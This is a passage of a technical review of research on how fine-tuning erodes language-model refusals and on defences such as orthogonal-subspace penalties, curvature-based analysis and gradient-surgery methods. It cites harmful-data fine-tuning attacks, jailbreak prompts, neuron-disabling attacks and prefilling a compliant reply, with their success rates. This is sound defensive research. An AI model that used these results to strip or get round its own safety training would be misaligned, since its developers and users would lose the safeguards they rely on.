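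They also report that the cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction is about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and take this as a sign that harm lies in the orthogonal space. But with so many dimensions, nearly any direction is close to orthogonal to the alignment direction. The random figure is also odd, because it should be around 0.00001 for 7 billion independent weights. It should also vary between draws, but the six published values differ by only about 0.1%. The table of cosines doesn't include benign updates, which are probably close to orthogonal as well.

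This makes it hard to say what the penalty does. If the alignment update enters the formula as one long vector, the penalty applies to nearly all of a harmful update, and probably nearly all of a benign one. If it enters as a full-rank square matrix, the penalty is zero. The penalty had a clear effect, so it may have worked mainly by limiting how far the weights could move. Yang and colleagues tried penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmfulness stayed high. With a cosine of 0.0006, there was almost no such movement to penalise, so this comparison can't show that the direction matters.

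In one test, AsFT reduced harmful replies while matching the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. After training on 1,000 news articles, with 10% replaced by harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 17.6% of harmful requests with ordinary fine-tuning, 5.6% with Safe LoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. Accuracy was 84.3%, 81.2% and 84.3%, respectively. With Lisa, a method that limits drift in another way, the harmful reply rate was 16.8%. This is some evidence that AsFT does more than limit how far the weights move, although the two methods differ in other respects. A penalty on the total size of the update, tuned equally carefully, would be a better comparison.

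Methods that treat orthogonal movement as safe measure orthogonality against a layer's inputs or outputs on harmful prompts. *SaLoRA* (2025) finds the main directions of the layer's outputs on these prompts and keeps the adapter's outputs orthogonal to them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts updates to input directions along which harmful prompts produce little activation, so the layer's outputs on those prompts hardly change.

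A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose its weight matrix is the identity, a harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 0), and the alignment update changes only the top-left weight. The table shows how each method treats an update to a single weight.

| Weight that changes | Change in output on the harmful prompt | AsFT | SaLoRA | *Preventing Safety Drift* |
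|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Along (1, 0) | Allows | Removes | Removes |
| Bottom left | Along (0, 1) | Penalises | Allows | Removes |
| Bottom right | None | Penalises | Allows | Allows |

AsFT and SaLoRA give different results on every row, though both describe their rule in terms of orthogonality. AsFT uses the alignment update, which records where earlier training moved the weights, while SaLoRA uses activations, which show which weight changes would affect the model's response to particular prompts. Only the change to the bottom-right weight is certain to leave this layer's output on the harmful prompt unchanged, yet AsFT penalises it. SaLoRA's guarantee covers only one layer at a time, and only prompts that resemble the ones used to build the subspace.

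A similar ambiguity affects *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which reports that safety training with LoRA changes weights in directions almost orthogonal to the main directions of the model's weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with over 0.4 when safety training updated all the weights. This may help explain why LoRA safety training does little damage to general ability. But random directions in a layer 4,096 wide have cosines of about 0.016, and the largest of a few hundred would be about 0.05, so many other low-rank updates might also look almost orthogonal. An update orthogonal to the model's existing weights could also still overlap with the changes a later task makes.

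### Whether the findings conflict

The findings of Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues seem to conflict mostly because the two groups asked different questions. Wei and colleagues deleted weights from a finished model and found some that matter more for refusals than for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered later weight updates and found that the alignment directions don't separate harmful learning from useful learning. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning can weaken refusals without changing the weights that refusals originally depended on, as the freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests.

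The defences are harder to compare because their success doesn't prove the theory behind them. Safe LoRA and AsFT can improve safety by shrinking an update in the right layers or limiting its overall size, even if no subspace meets the two conditions. Ponkshe and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each candidate subspace with random ones of the same size, but Hsu's and Yang's main comparisons lack such a control. Ponkshe's conclusion that subspace defences face fundamental limits is broader than the evidence. The experiments used small models, one harmful dataset and mostly maths as the useful task, and they tested only output directions from two kinds of weight difference.

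The evidence is strongest against filtering a finished update with a fixed subspace taken from the alignment update. It is weaker against subspaces built from activations, with which Kim and colleagues had some success. It hardly applies to methods that recompute the safety gradient during training, such as SafeGrad, because they don't assume that the same directions matter throughout.

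## How curvature turns orthogonal updates into safety loss

Defences that use a fixed subspace rely on the assumption that training will do little harm if it moves at right angles to the directions that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that ordinary gradient descent doesn't stay at right angles. Even if the first step on a harmless task avoids those directions completely, the curvature of the task loss can bend later steps into them.

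### When the safety gradient vanishes

To second order, the Taylor expansion of the safety loss L for a small change Δ to the weights θ is

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨g, Δ⟩ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the safety gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a model that is already optimal for safety, g is zero, so the harm comes from the last term and grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature along Δ is 100, moving the weights by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005, and moving them ten times as far raises it by 0.5.

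The cosine between the safety gradient and the task gradient is undefined where the safety gradient is zero, because a zero gradient has no direction. Measuring it on a batch would still give a number. Suppose a model words its refusals in many ways, and the safety data contains each wording exactly as often as the model produces it. The gradients of individual refusals cancel on average, since one wording can only gain probability if others lose it, but a batch of ten refusals would still give a gradient made entirely of sampling noise. Real safety data usually contains refusals the model didn't write, so the average gradient isn't zero, but part of it pushes the model toward the wording rather than toward refusing.

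SafeGrad's default safety loss is the KL divergence from the starting model. This loss has zero gradient at the first step, so gradient surgery based on it can't change that step.

Research on forgetting had already used this expansion. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reasons that long pretraining leaves only a small gradient, so forgetting during fine-tuning depends mostly on the squared distance the weights move times the curvature in that direction. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same argument for any ability at which the starting model is already locally optimal. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied the expansion to safety and suggests that sharper curvature may explain why models forget safety tasks more than capability tasks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the resulting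 bound is uninformative once the weights have moved far. The expansion also doesn't explain why training on a harmless task would move the weights in a sensitive direction.

### Why random updates should be harmless

Springer and colleagues treat refusing harmful requests as one of several skills, each with its own distribution of ideal answers. They assume that the starting model matches this distribution exactly. The loss of safety is then the average KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's, and for small changes it is

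safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, here averaged over answers drawn from the model rather than over fixed target answers. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace the assumption of a perfect match with a weaker one, that the safety loss is at least as large as the quadratic formula, up to a cubic error.

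If fine-tuning moved the weights a distance η in a random direction, the expected safety loss would be

η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

where n is the number of weights. Take a model with 3 billion weights, ten sensitive directions with an eigenvalue of 100 each, and no sensitivity elsewhere. A random move of length 1 costs about 0.0000002 on average, while the same move along a sensitive direction costs 50. This is the usual reason for expecting unrelated tasks to leave safety alone.

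Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so its updates can't be like random ones. The simplest explanation is that the task gradient has a component of length c in the sensitive subspace. Training for a time t then moves the weights by about ct in that subspace, and the safety loss grows as t². Springer and colleagues mainly study what happens when this overlap is close to zero.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

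The Alignment Instability Condition consists of three properties. Here g is the task gradient at the start, H is now the Hessian of the task loss, and P is the projection onto the sensitive subspace.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of the task gradient inside the sensitive subspace, Pg, has length at most ε.
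3. **Curvature coupling.** The length of F^½PHg is at least γ, a positive number.

The product Hg describes how the task gradient changes as the weights move along it, so the curvature of the task loss determines how the path bends. If Hg has a component in the sensitive subspace, the path will turn into that subspace even though it started outside. The amount of safety lost then depends on the curvature of the safety loss.

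The proof uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which time t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Expanding the path around its start gives

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

By the second property, −tg lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, so the movement inside it comes mostly from ½t²Hg. The distance into the subspace grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, which makes it at least about

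½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Springer and colleagues write the law as λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the safety curvature through F^½, so the λ counts it twice.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. Let the task loss be −x + 0.1xy and the safety loss be 50y². At the start, the task gradient is (−1, 0). The task Hessian has 0.1 in its off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in the y direction. The first step changes only x, so it doesn't affect the safety loss.

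As x grows, however, the task gradient in the y direction becomes 0.1x, so training starts to lower y. After time t, x is about t and y is about −0.05t². The safety loss is therefore about 50 × 0.0025t⁴, or 0.125t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The last column of the table shows the case with no coupling and a constant task gradient of (−1, 0.1), which overlaps slightly with the sensitive direction from the start.

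| Time | y | Safety loss | Cosine between safety and task gradients | Safety loss from direct overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.008 | −0.05 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.125 | −0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.19 | 2.0 |

Growth with the fourth power could explain why a model seems stable for a while and then fails abruptly, but it doesn't explain damage in the first few steps well, because t⁴ is smaller than t² when t is small. At time 0.5, a slight direct overlap has done 16 times as much damage as the coupling. Springer and colleagues nevertheless say that the fourth power explains why safety can collapse so quickly, citing reports of sharp drops within five gradient steps.

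The example also shows that curvature and gradient conflict are compatible explanations, because curvature creates a conflict that didn't exist at the start. In gradient flow, the safety loss rises at a rate equal to minus the inner product of the safety and task gradients, so it rises only when they conflict. Here the inner product is about −0.5t³, and integrating the resulting rate of increase over time gives 0.125t⁴. Measuring the cosine only before fine-tuning would miss this conflict. The cosines that appear later are modest, similar in size to those Yi and colleagues measured on partly or wholly harmful data.

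### What the theorems prove

The main theorem gives a lower bound on movement into the sensitive subspace. Weighted by F^½, the distance is at least

½γt² − √λ_max × εt − terms of order t³

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. The bound is only useful in a limited window. In the example, γ is 1 and √λ_max is 10, so if ε were 0.01 the bound would be negative until time 0.2. If t is large, the t³ terms can outweigh the rest. And if the coupling is zero, the theorem predicts nothing.

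The step from distance to safety loss has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss can be off by as much as the order of the cube of the total distance moved. That distance is about t, mostly in harmless directions, so the error could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training.

A small change to the example shows why this gap matters. Suppose the safety loss is 50(y + 0.05x²)² instead of 50y². At the start, the new loss has the same value, gradient and curvature, so all three properties still hold with the same γ. But the set of perfectly safe weights is now the curve y = −0.05x² instead of the line y = 0, and training follows that curve almost exactly. At time 1 the safety loss is below 0.000001 rather than 0.125. The three properties therefore don't guarantee fourth-power growth. Such a close match would be a coincidence in a real model, so one would still normally expect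 fourth-power growth from an orthogonal start. But the amount of growth also depends on how the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. An appendix to the paper requires the coupling to be stronger than the rotation effect, a condition missing from the main statement.

The paper calls the loss of safety under these conditions "structurally inevitable". Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), four of the same authors, are more cautious in a June abstract. They write that static first-order protection "can fail" under these conditions, which is closer to what the mathematics supports. A paper index lists the abstract under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, apparently by mistake.

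### Whether projection must fail

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. Their theorem doesn't cover projected updates, because it describes gradient flow without projection. If a developer removes the sensitive part of every step, the weights never move in the original sensitive directions, however strong the coupling is. A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate, because the directions it protects may no longer be the ones that matter.

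The two versions of the example behave in opposite ways. The table shows the safety loss after time t for training without projection, with a fixed projection that removes the y part of every step, and with a projection that follows the sensitive direction as it rotates.

| Safety loss function | No projection | Fixed projection | Updated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50y² | 0.125t⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| 50(y + 0.05x²)² | Almost 0 | 0.125t⁴ | 0 |

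The fixed projection prevents all of the damage when the safe weights lie on a straight line, but it causes the damage when they lie on a curve, because it stops y from falling as x grows. Updating the projection works in both cases. Springer and colleagues exempt projections that developers update continually to track the sensitive subspace, so their argument applies mainly to fixed projections.

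How quickly a fixed projection goes out of date has to be measured. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, found that the subspace spanned by the gradients of several ordinary language tasks rotated within 16 to 80 training steps. Safety directions might be more stable. Kim and colleagues found that freezing a tenth of their rewritten coefficients helped, so a fixed set can be useful.

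### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and estimated the Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest in every layer, as low-rank sensitivity requires.

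A matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, though, so some concentration was certain. The experiment also had no comparison with ordinary text, but Guo and colleagues made one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. They also found that extra safety training made the largest eigenvalues for refusals about 100 times smaller in most layers. Part of that drop probably comes from the estimate itself, which shrinks as the target refusals become more likely. Safety training may still flatten the safety loss overall, even if the remaining sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.

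The other test used what Springer and colleagues call the overlap score:

overlap score = δᵀFδ

where δ is the finished weight change, compressed in the same way as the gradients. Apart from a factor of ½ and the compression, this is the quadratic formula for safety loss. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
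|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He's method | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
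| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to that of the openly harmful dataset, and the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. The Alpaca examples chosen by He's method made both models nearly as harmful as bad advice did, but their overlap score wasn't clearly different from those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that random projection added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too diverse. This result matters because the theory is meant to explain how harmless data breaks safety, and the chosen Alpaca examples were the only data in the middle group that was actually harmless. The maths problems also fit the theory poorly, since they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 even though their overlap score was low.

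Even in the successful cases, the overlap score may reflect only how far training moved the weights, because it grows with the squared length of the weight change. Dividing by the squared length, or repeating the calculation with a Fisher matrix for ordinary text, would show whether the safety directions also matter. Because the score requires the finished weight change, a developer can compute it only after training, though still before testing the model on harmful requests.

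Under LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations. LoRA may add strong new directions to the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant. It may also strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score doesn't measure. The second explanation is hard to accept because the final weight change already includes any drift that the coupling caused.

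They didn't measure the coupling, saying that the second-order calculations take too much compute. But Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, which can be calculated without building the Hessian. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used two such products to measure a related quantity, how much the result changes when a step on task A comes before a step on task B instead of after it. Their main experiments covered nine models with up to 7 billion parameters, with extra checks at 13 to 14 billion. When they used the same examples to predict and measure this difference, the median ratio of the measured value to the predicted one was 1.002. But when they made predictions on one sample and checked them on another, the method failed to predict the effects on the tasks. A developer could probably measure γ on a given batch, but that measurement might not predict much about a whole fine-tuning run.

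*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* supports the broader idea that curvature can do damage without gradient conflict. It describes training Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a mixture of narrow fine-tuning data and pretraining data, then on pretraining data alone. At each step of this second stage, the change in the fine-tuning loss splits into a gradient part and a curvature part. The curvature part mattered more when the original mixture had contained more narrow data, and it could erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients didn't conflict. This mechanism differs from the one in Springer's theorem because it comes from taking finite steps across a sharply curved loss. It disappears as the steps shrink, while Springer's drift remains.

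Springer and colleagues didn't test the fourth-power law, because they measured safety only after training. To test it directly, one could save many checkpoints early in training and measure each one's KL divergence from the starting model on harmful requests. On a log-log plot of divergence against training time, the slope should be about 4 if the task gradient starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, and about 2 if it overlaps with them. The test would need large batches, because noise in small ones randomly pushes the weights into sensitive directions and adds damage that grows in proportion to training time. It would also need plain gradient descent, because Adam's rescaling changes the direction in which the weights move.

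### Safety geometry after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning pushes a model out of a safe region without destroying that region. If so, a short move in the right direction might restore the model's safety. They measured the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Dolly. The two sets of losses had a correlation of at least 0.99 with LoRA and 0.85 to 0.99 when they trained all the weights. For harmless test sets, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

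In a 2025 preprint, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also changed a Llama-3 8B model's weights along two directions, computed the loss at each point of a 20 by 20 grid, and compared the pattern of curvature before and after fine-tuning. They measured the difference as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two patterns. The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. In a second comparison, with LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%.

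These results fit a model that has moved up the side of a valley, since a quadratic valley has the same curvature everywhere. But they don't show that the models stayed safe. A correlation stays at 1 if every loss falls by the same amount, and the average loss on harmful content did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09. Among the LoRA models with correlations above 0.99, the rate of answering harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1 8B and from zero to more than 20% for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-2 7B. Because the loss formula covers whole input sequences, the correlations may also partly reflect how predictable the harmful requests are, rather than how willing the model is to answer them.

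The repair method that Bach and colleagues built on this idea works better than the argument for it. It raises the loss on harmful content by moving the weights along

Δ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H is an approximate Hessian, built mostly from the task data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the move in directions where the task loss curves sharply, so the repair does less damage to the task. In the preprint, three rounds of this, with 50 harmful examples for the gradient and 256 more for the Hessian, cut the harmful response rate from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen and from 21.4% to zero for Llama-2. The loss on the fine-tuning task rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2, and accuracy on maths problems improved in all three models.

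It is unclear how much of this success depends on curvature. Bach and colleagues compare their method with plain gradient steps only by plotting both methods' paths, and other researchers have restored refusals by training on ten safety examples or even one. The repair was also incomplete. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply, the repaired Llama-3.1 model gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

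## Removing conflict while a model learns a new task

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use gradient surgery to remove conflict as well as measure it. Removing the conflict also tests whether learning the task can be separated from losing refusals. If the model still learns the task almost as well, the two were largely separable, and the task didn't need the conflicting part of the gradient. If accuracy drops sharply, they were not separable, at least by that method.

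### SafeGrad's one-sided projection

SafeGrad, the method from Yi and colleagues, uses the same projection as PCGrad but corrects only one of the two gradients. When the customer's gradient g_user conflicts with the safety gradient g_safe, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part to get g_user′ and leaves g_safe alone. The update then follows g_user′ + ρg_safe, where ρ is 1 by default. If the gradients don't conflict, g_user stays as it is. Because the safety gradient is never changed, a small enough step of plain gradient descent always lowers the safety loss on the current batch. The task has no such guarantee, and its loss can rise if the safety gradient is much the longer of the two. (SafeGrad passes the result to AdamW, so even the guarantee for safety holds only approximately.)

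Like other surgery methods, this is a weighted sum in which the weights change from step to step. When there is a conflict, the update equals g_user plus the safety gradient multiplied by

ρ + |cos φ| × |g_user| / |g_safe|

where φ is the angle between the gradients. With a cosine of −0.16 and gradients of equal length, the safety weight rises only from 1 to 1.16. If the safety gradient is a twentieth as long as the customer's, it rises to 4.2.

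The length of the safety gradient depends on the safety loss, which by default is the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model gives the next token t a probability p₀(t) and the fine-tuned model gives it p(t), the loss at that position is

Σ p₀(t) ln(p₀(t) / p(t))

Suppose the original model starts a refusal with probability 0.9, and fine-tuning lowers this to 0.5. If we treat all other openings as one alternative, the loss rises from 0 to about 0.37. The gradient is zero at the start and stays small while the model remains close to the original, so the projection can raise the safety weight a lot.

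### SafeGrad's results

Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into 1,000 training examples, at five shares from 5% to 25%, and gave SafeGrad 100 safety examples. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 model to classify replies to 1,000 harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. The table shows averages over the five shares.

| Model and task | Harmful replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
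|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, film reviews (SST2) | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, news topics (AGNews) | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths (GSM8K) | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

SafeGrad lowered task performance by less than a percentage point in every classification test, and maths accuracy was higher with it. But this mostly shows that harmful examples can be separated from harmless ones in the same dataset. On purely harmless film reviews, the cosine between the safety and task gradients was slightly positive, so there was little conflict to remove. The projection mainly removes what the harmful examples contributed, and the model doesn't need those examples to classify reviews.

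Film reviews are also an easy task for a chat model, which can probably label most of them correctly without any fine-tuning. When Yi and colleagues raised the safety weight ρ 200-fold, from 0.5 to 100, accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. Such a small drop means that the task conflicts little with safety or required little learning. The maths result is harder to interpret because Yi and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning. SafeGrad may have helped Gemma learn, or stopped fine-tuning from damaging maths skills it already had.

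The harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. The safety gradient is therefore well matched to both the attack and the test. If an attacker trained on a kind of harm missing from the safety examples, the projection might leave most of the attack's gradient intact.

### How much the projection contributes

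SafeInstr, which mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, is the closest thing to a comparison without projection. With 20% harmful data and film reviews as the task, the rates of harmful replies were as follows.

| Safety loss | No projection | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on refusals | 32.7% (SafeInstr) | 11.7% |
| KL divergence from the original model | Not tested | 4.4% |

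The KL loss clearly helps, especially with little safety data. With projection and only ten safety examples, the rate was 31.5% with cross-entropy and 4.6% with the KL loss. But the KL version used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, while the cross-entropy version used about twice as much.

The gap between 32.7% and 11.7% may not be due to projection alone, because the two methods also differ in how often they use the safety data. SafeInstr goes through its 100 safety examples once per pass, or ten times in total. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at each of its 1,000 steps. If those batches contain ten examples, like the task batches, it uses each safety example about 100 times. Giving mixed-in refusals ten times as much weight might close much of the gap. At 5% harmful data, SafeInstr did about as well as SafeGrad without extra weight, with 3.1% harmful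 replies compared to 3.3%.

The missing experiment is to train on the task loss plus the KL loss, with a tuned safety weight and no projection. SafeGrad's projection only changes that weight, so this experiment would test whether changing it at every step is better than choosing it once.

### Projecting against a subspace or at random

Zhang and colleagues propose safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace. They find that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. They report that SPF keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data is deliberately harmful, and that the protection lasts through long training. They also prove that the task loss still converges and that the drop in safety is bounded.

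When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard, from Gao and colleagues, removes the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random, and adds the result to the other. The choice is random so that the method doesn't always favour the same objective. NeuronGuard's safety training, which disables some neurons, is also more demanding than SafeGrad's.

With Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronGuard lowered accuracy by one percentage point on film reviews and news topics and by three points on grammar judgements and maths. With Qwen2.5-7B, maths accuracy fell from 65% to 58%, so the loss can be larger on harder tasks. In the Llama model trained on film reviews, attacks that rewrite the prompt succeeded 15% to 35% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with NeuronGuard. The success rate of an attack that disables safety neurons fell from 89% to 4%. The safety training used BeaverTails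 and the tests used StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, so they test generalisation better than SafeGrad's tests do.

In NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues kept the losses the same and changed only how they combined the gradients, a comparison that SafeGrad lacks. These are their results for Llama on film reviews.

| Combination | Task accuracy | Success of the neuron attack |
|---|---|---|
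| Plain sum | 59% | 80% |
| Correct both gradients | 66% | 22% |
| Correct one at random | 92% | 4% |

This looks like strong evidence for surgery, but the pattern is odd because the random method follows, on average, a direction midway between two methods that both did far worse. In the earlier example with gradients (3, −1) and (0, 2), correcting only the first gives a total of (3, 2), and correcting only the second gives (3.6, 0.8). Their average, (3.3, 1.4), is halfway between the plain sum, (3, 1), and the result of correcting both, (3.6, 1.8). The same is true for any two conflicting gradients.

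An accuracy of 59% is also close to guessing on a two-label task, and the plain sum did worse on safety as well. A trade-off would normally improve one while worsening the other, so failure on both suggests that training itself went wrong, perhaps because the settings didn't suit the plain sum. Gao and colleagues tried safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 with random projection, and accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%. They don't report the same test for the plain sum, where tuning the weight matters most.

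### How ASCENT changes the weights

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to make a model safer during fine-tuning than it was before. The method alternates between small updates that improve safety and ordinary task training, and it weakens the harmful parts of the task training. (This Qi is not the Qi who led the 2023 study of fine-tuning and safety.)

ASCENT starts from a safety score, which is the average rating of the model's replies to harmful requests. A higher score means safer replies, so the score's gradient G points towards safety, whereas the gradient of a safety loss points away from it. To estimate G, ASCENT has the model answer 50 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and uses Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. It then backpropagates through the judge and the model to find how each of the model's weights affects the judge's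 probability that an answer is safe.

For each weight matrix, ASCENT looks for the update that raises the predicted safety score most, subject to a maximum rank r and a maximum length b. With the singular value decomposition G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, the best update is

b(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ) / s, where s = √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

and the predicted gain is b × s. An update of rank r can use at most r pieces, so it should use the largest, and for a fixed length the inner product with G is greatest when their sizes are in proportion to the singular values. If the singular values are 4, 3 and 1, the best rank-2 update gains 5b, while following the whole gradient gains about 5.1b. The rank limit gives up a little predicted safety in return for changing fewer directions that the task might need.

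ASCENT then treats the task update Δ one safety direction at a time. The amount of Δ along direction i is cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔvᵢ. A positive amount should improve safety, so ASCENT keeps it. A negative amount should reduce safety, so ASCENT replaces it with

cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²), where wᵢ = σᵢ / s

Everything outside these r directions stays the same. Suppose there are two directions with singular values of 4 and 3, which gives weights wᵢ of 0.8 and 0.6, and the task update has components of −1 and 2 along them. Its predicted effect on safety is 4 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 2, so the update as a whole doesn't conflict with safety and SafeGrad's rule would not change it. With λ = 1, ASCENT shrinks the −1 to about −0.61 and keeps the 2, which raises the predicted effect to about 3.6. Removing the whole subspace, as some fixed-subspace defences do, would also remove the helpful component.

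The formula comes from minimising the squared change to the task update plus a penalty on its harmful parts. Qi and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and that its predicted effect on safety is never worse than that of the original update. This guarantee is weaker than that of full projection, because the formula shrinks the harmful parts without removing them.

### Gains in safety and usefulness

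Qi and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on four harmless tasks, using 2,000 examples and 80 training steps for each task. Models trained with ASCENT had better task scores and lower attack success rates than the original models in all 16 pairings of model and task. Task scores rose by up to 20.3 points, and attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, fell by up to 35.5 points.

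The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows the task score, then the attack success rate, both in per cent. The full-gradient and rank-32 versions are controls that add safety updates to ordinary task training. They use the same harmful prompts, judge and number of safety updates as ASCENT.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full-gradient safety updates | Rank-32 safety updates | ASCENT |
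|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 28.0 / 24.0 | 45.0 / 34.5 | 34.1 / 17.5 | 38.8 / 19.5 | 45.8 / 9.0 |
| News topics | 78.6 / 24.0 | 94.0 / 39.0 | 81.4 / 18.0 | 87.4 / 20.0 | 95.0 / 2.5 |
| Maths | 82.4 / 24.0 | 86.0 / 29.0 | 73.0 / 16.5 | 79.6 / 18.0 | 86.6 / 9.5 |
| Science questions | 77.6 / 24.0 | 86.0 / 31.5 | 72.6 / 17.0 | 79.0 / 18.5 | 87.6 / 5.5 |

Extra safety training alone can't explain these results, because both controls had it and did worse on both measures. Limiting the rank of the safety updates reduced the damage to the task. Averaged across Llama and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, full-gradient updates lowered task scores by 12.7 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rank-32 updates lowered them by 6.6, and ASCENT raised them by 0.9.

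It is much less clear why ASCENT does better than the rank-32 control. The only stated difference is the shrinking formula, which does very little with the published settings. Because the squares of the weights wᵢ always add up to 1, applying the formula once with λ = 1 removes at most half of any harmful part, and only about 3% if the 32 directions are equally important. The formula adds nothing to the task update, and the safety updates have the same length with or without it. Yet Llama's maths accuracy was seven points higher with the formula. Perhaps repeated applications compound, or small changes build up over training, but the derivation doesn't predict an improvement this large. Qi and colleagues have released their code, so others can check.

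### How quickly safety directions go stale

A fixed projection can fail if the safety directions rotate during training. Qi and colleagues measured how quickly they rotate by computing the cosine between the top 32 pieces of G at one training step and the same pieces some steps later. The cosine stayed above their threshold of 0.8 for 16 steps in all 16 combinations of model and task, but in at least one it fell below the threshold soon after. ASCENT therefore re-estimates the directions every 16 steps. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the gradients of ordinary language tasks rotate over a similar number of steps.

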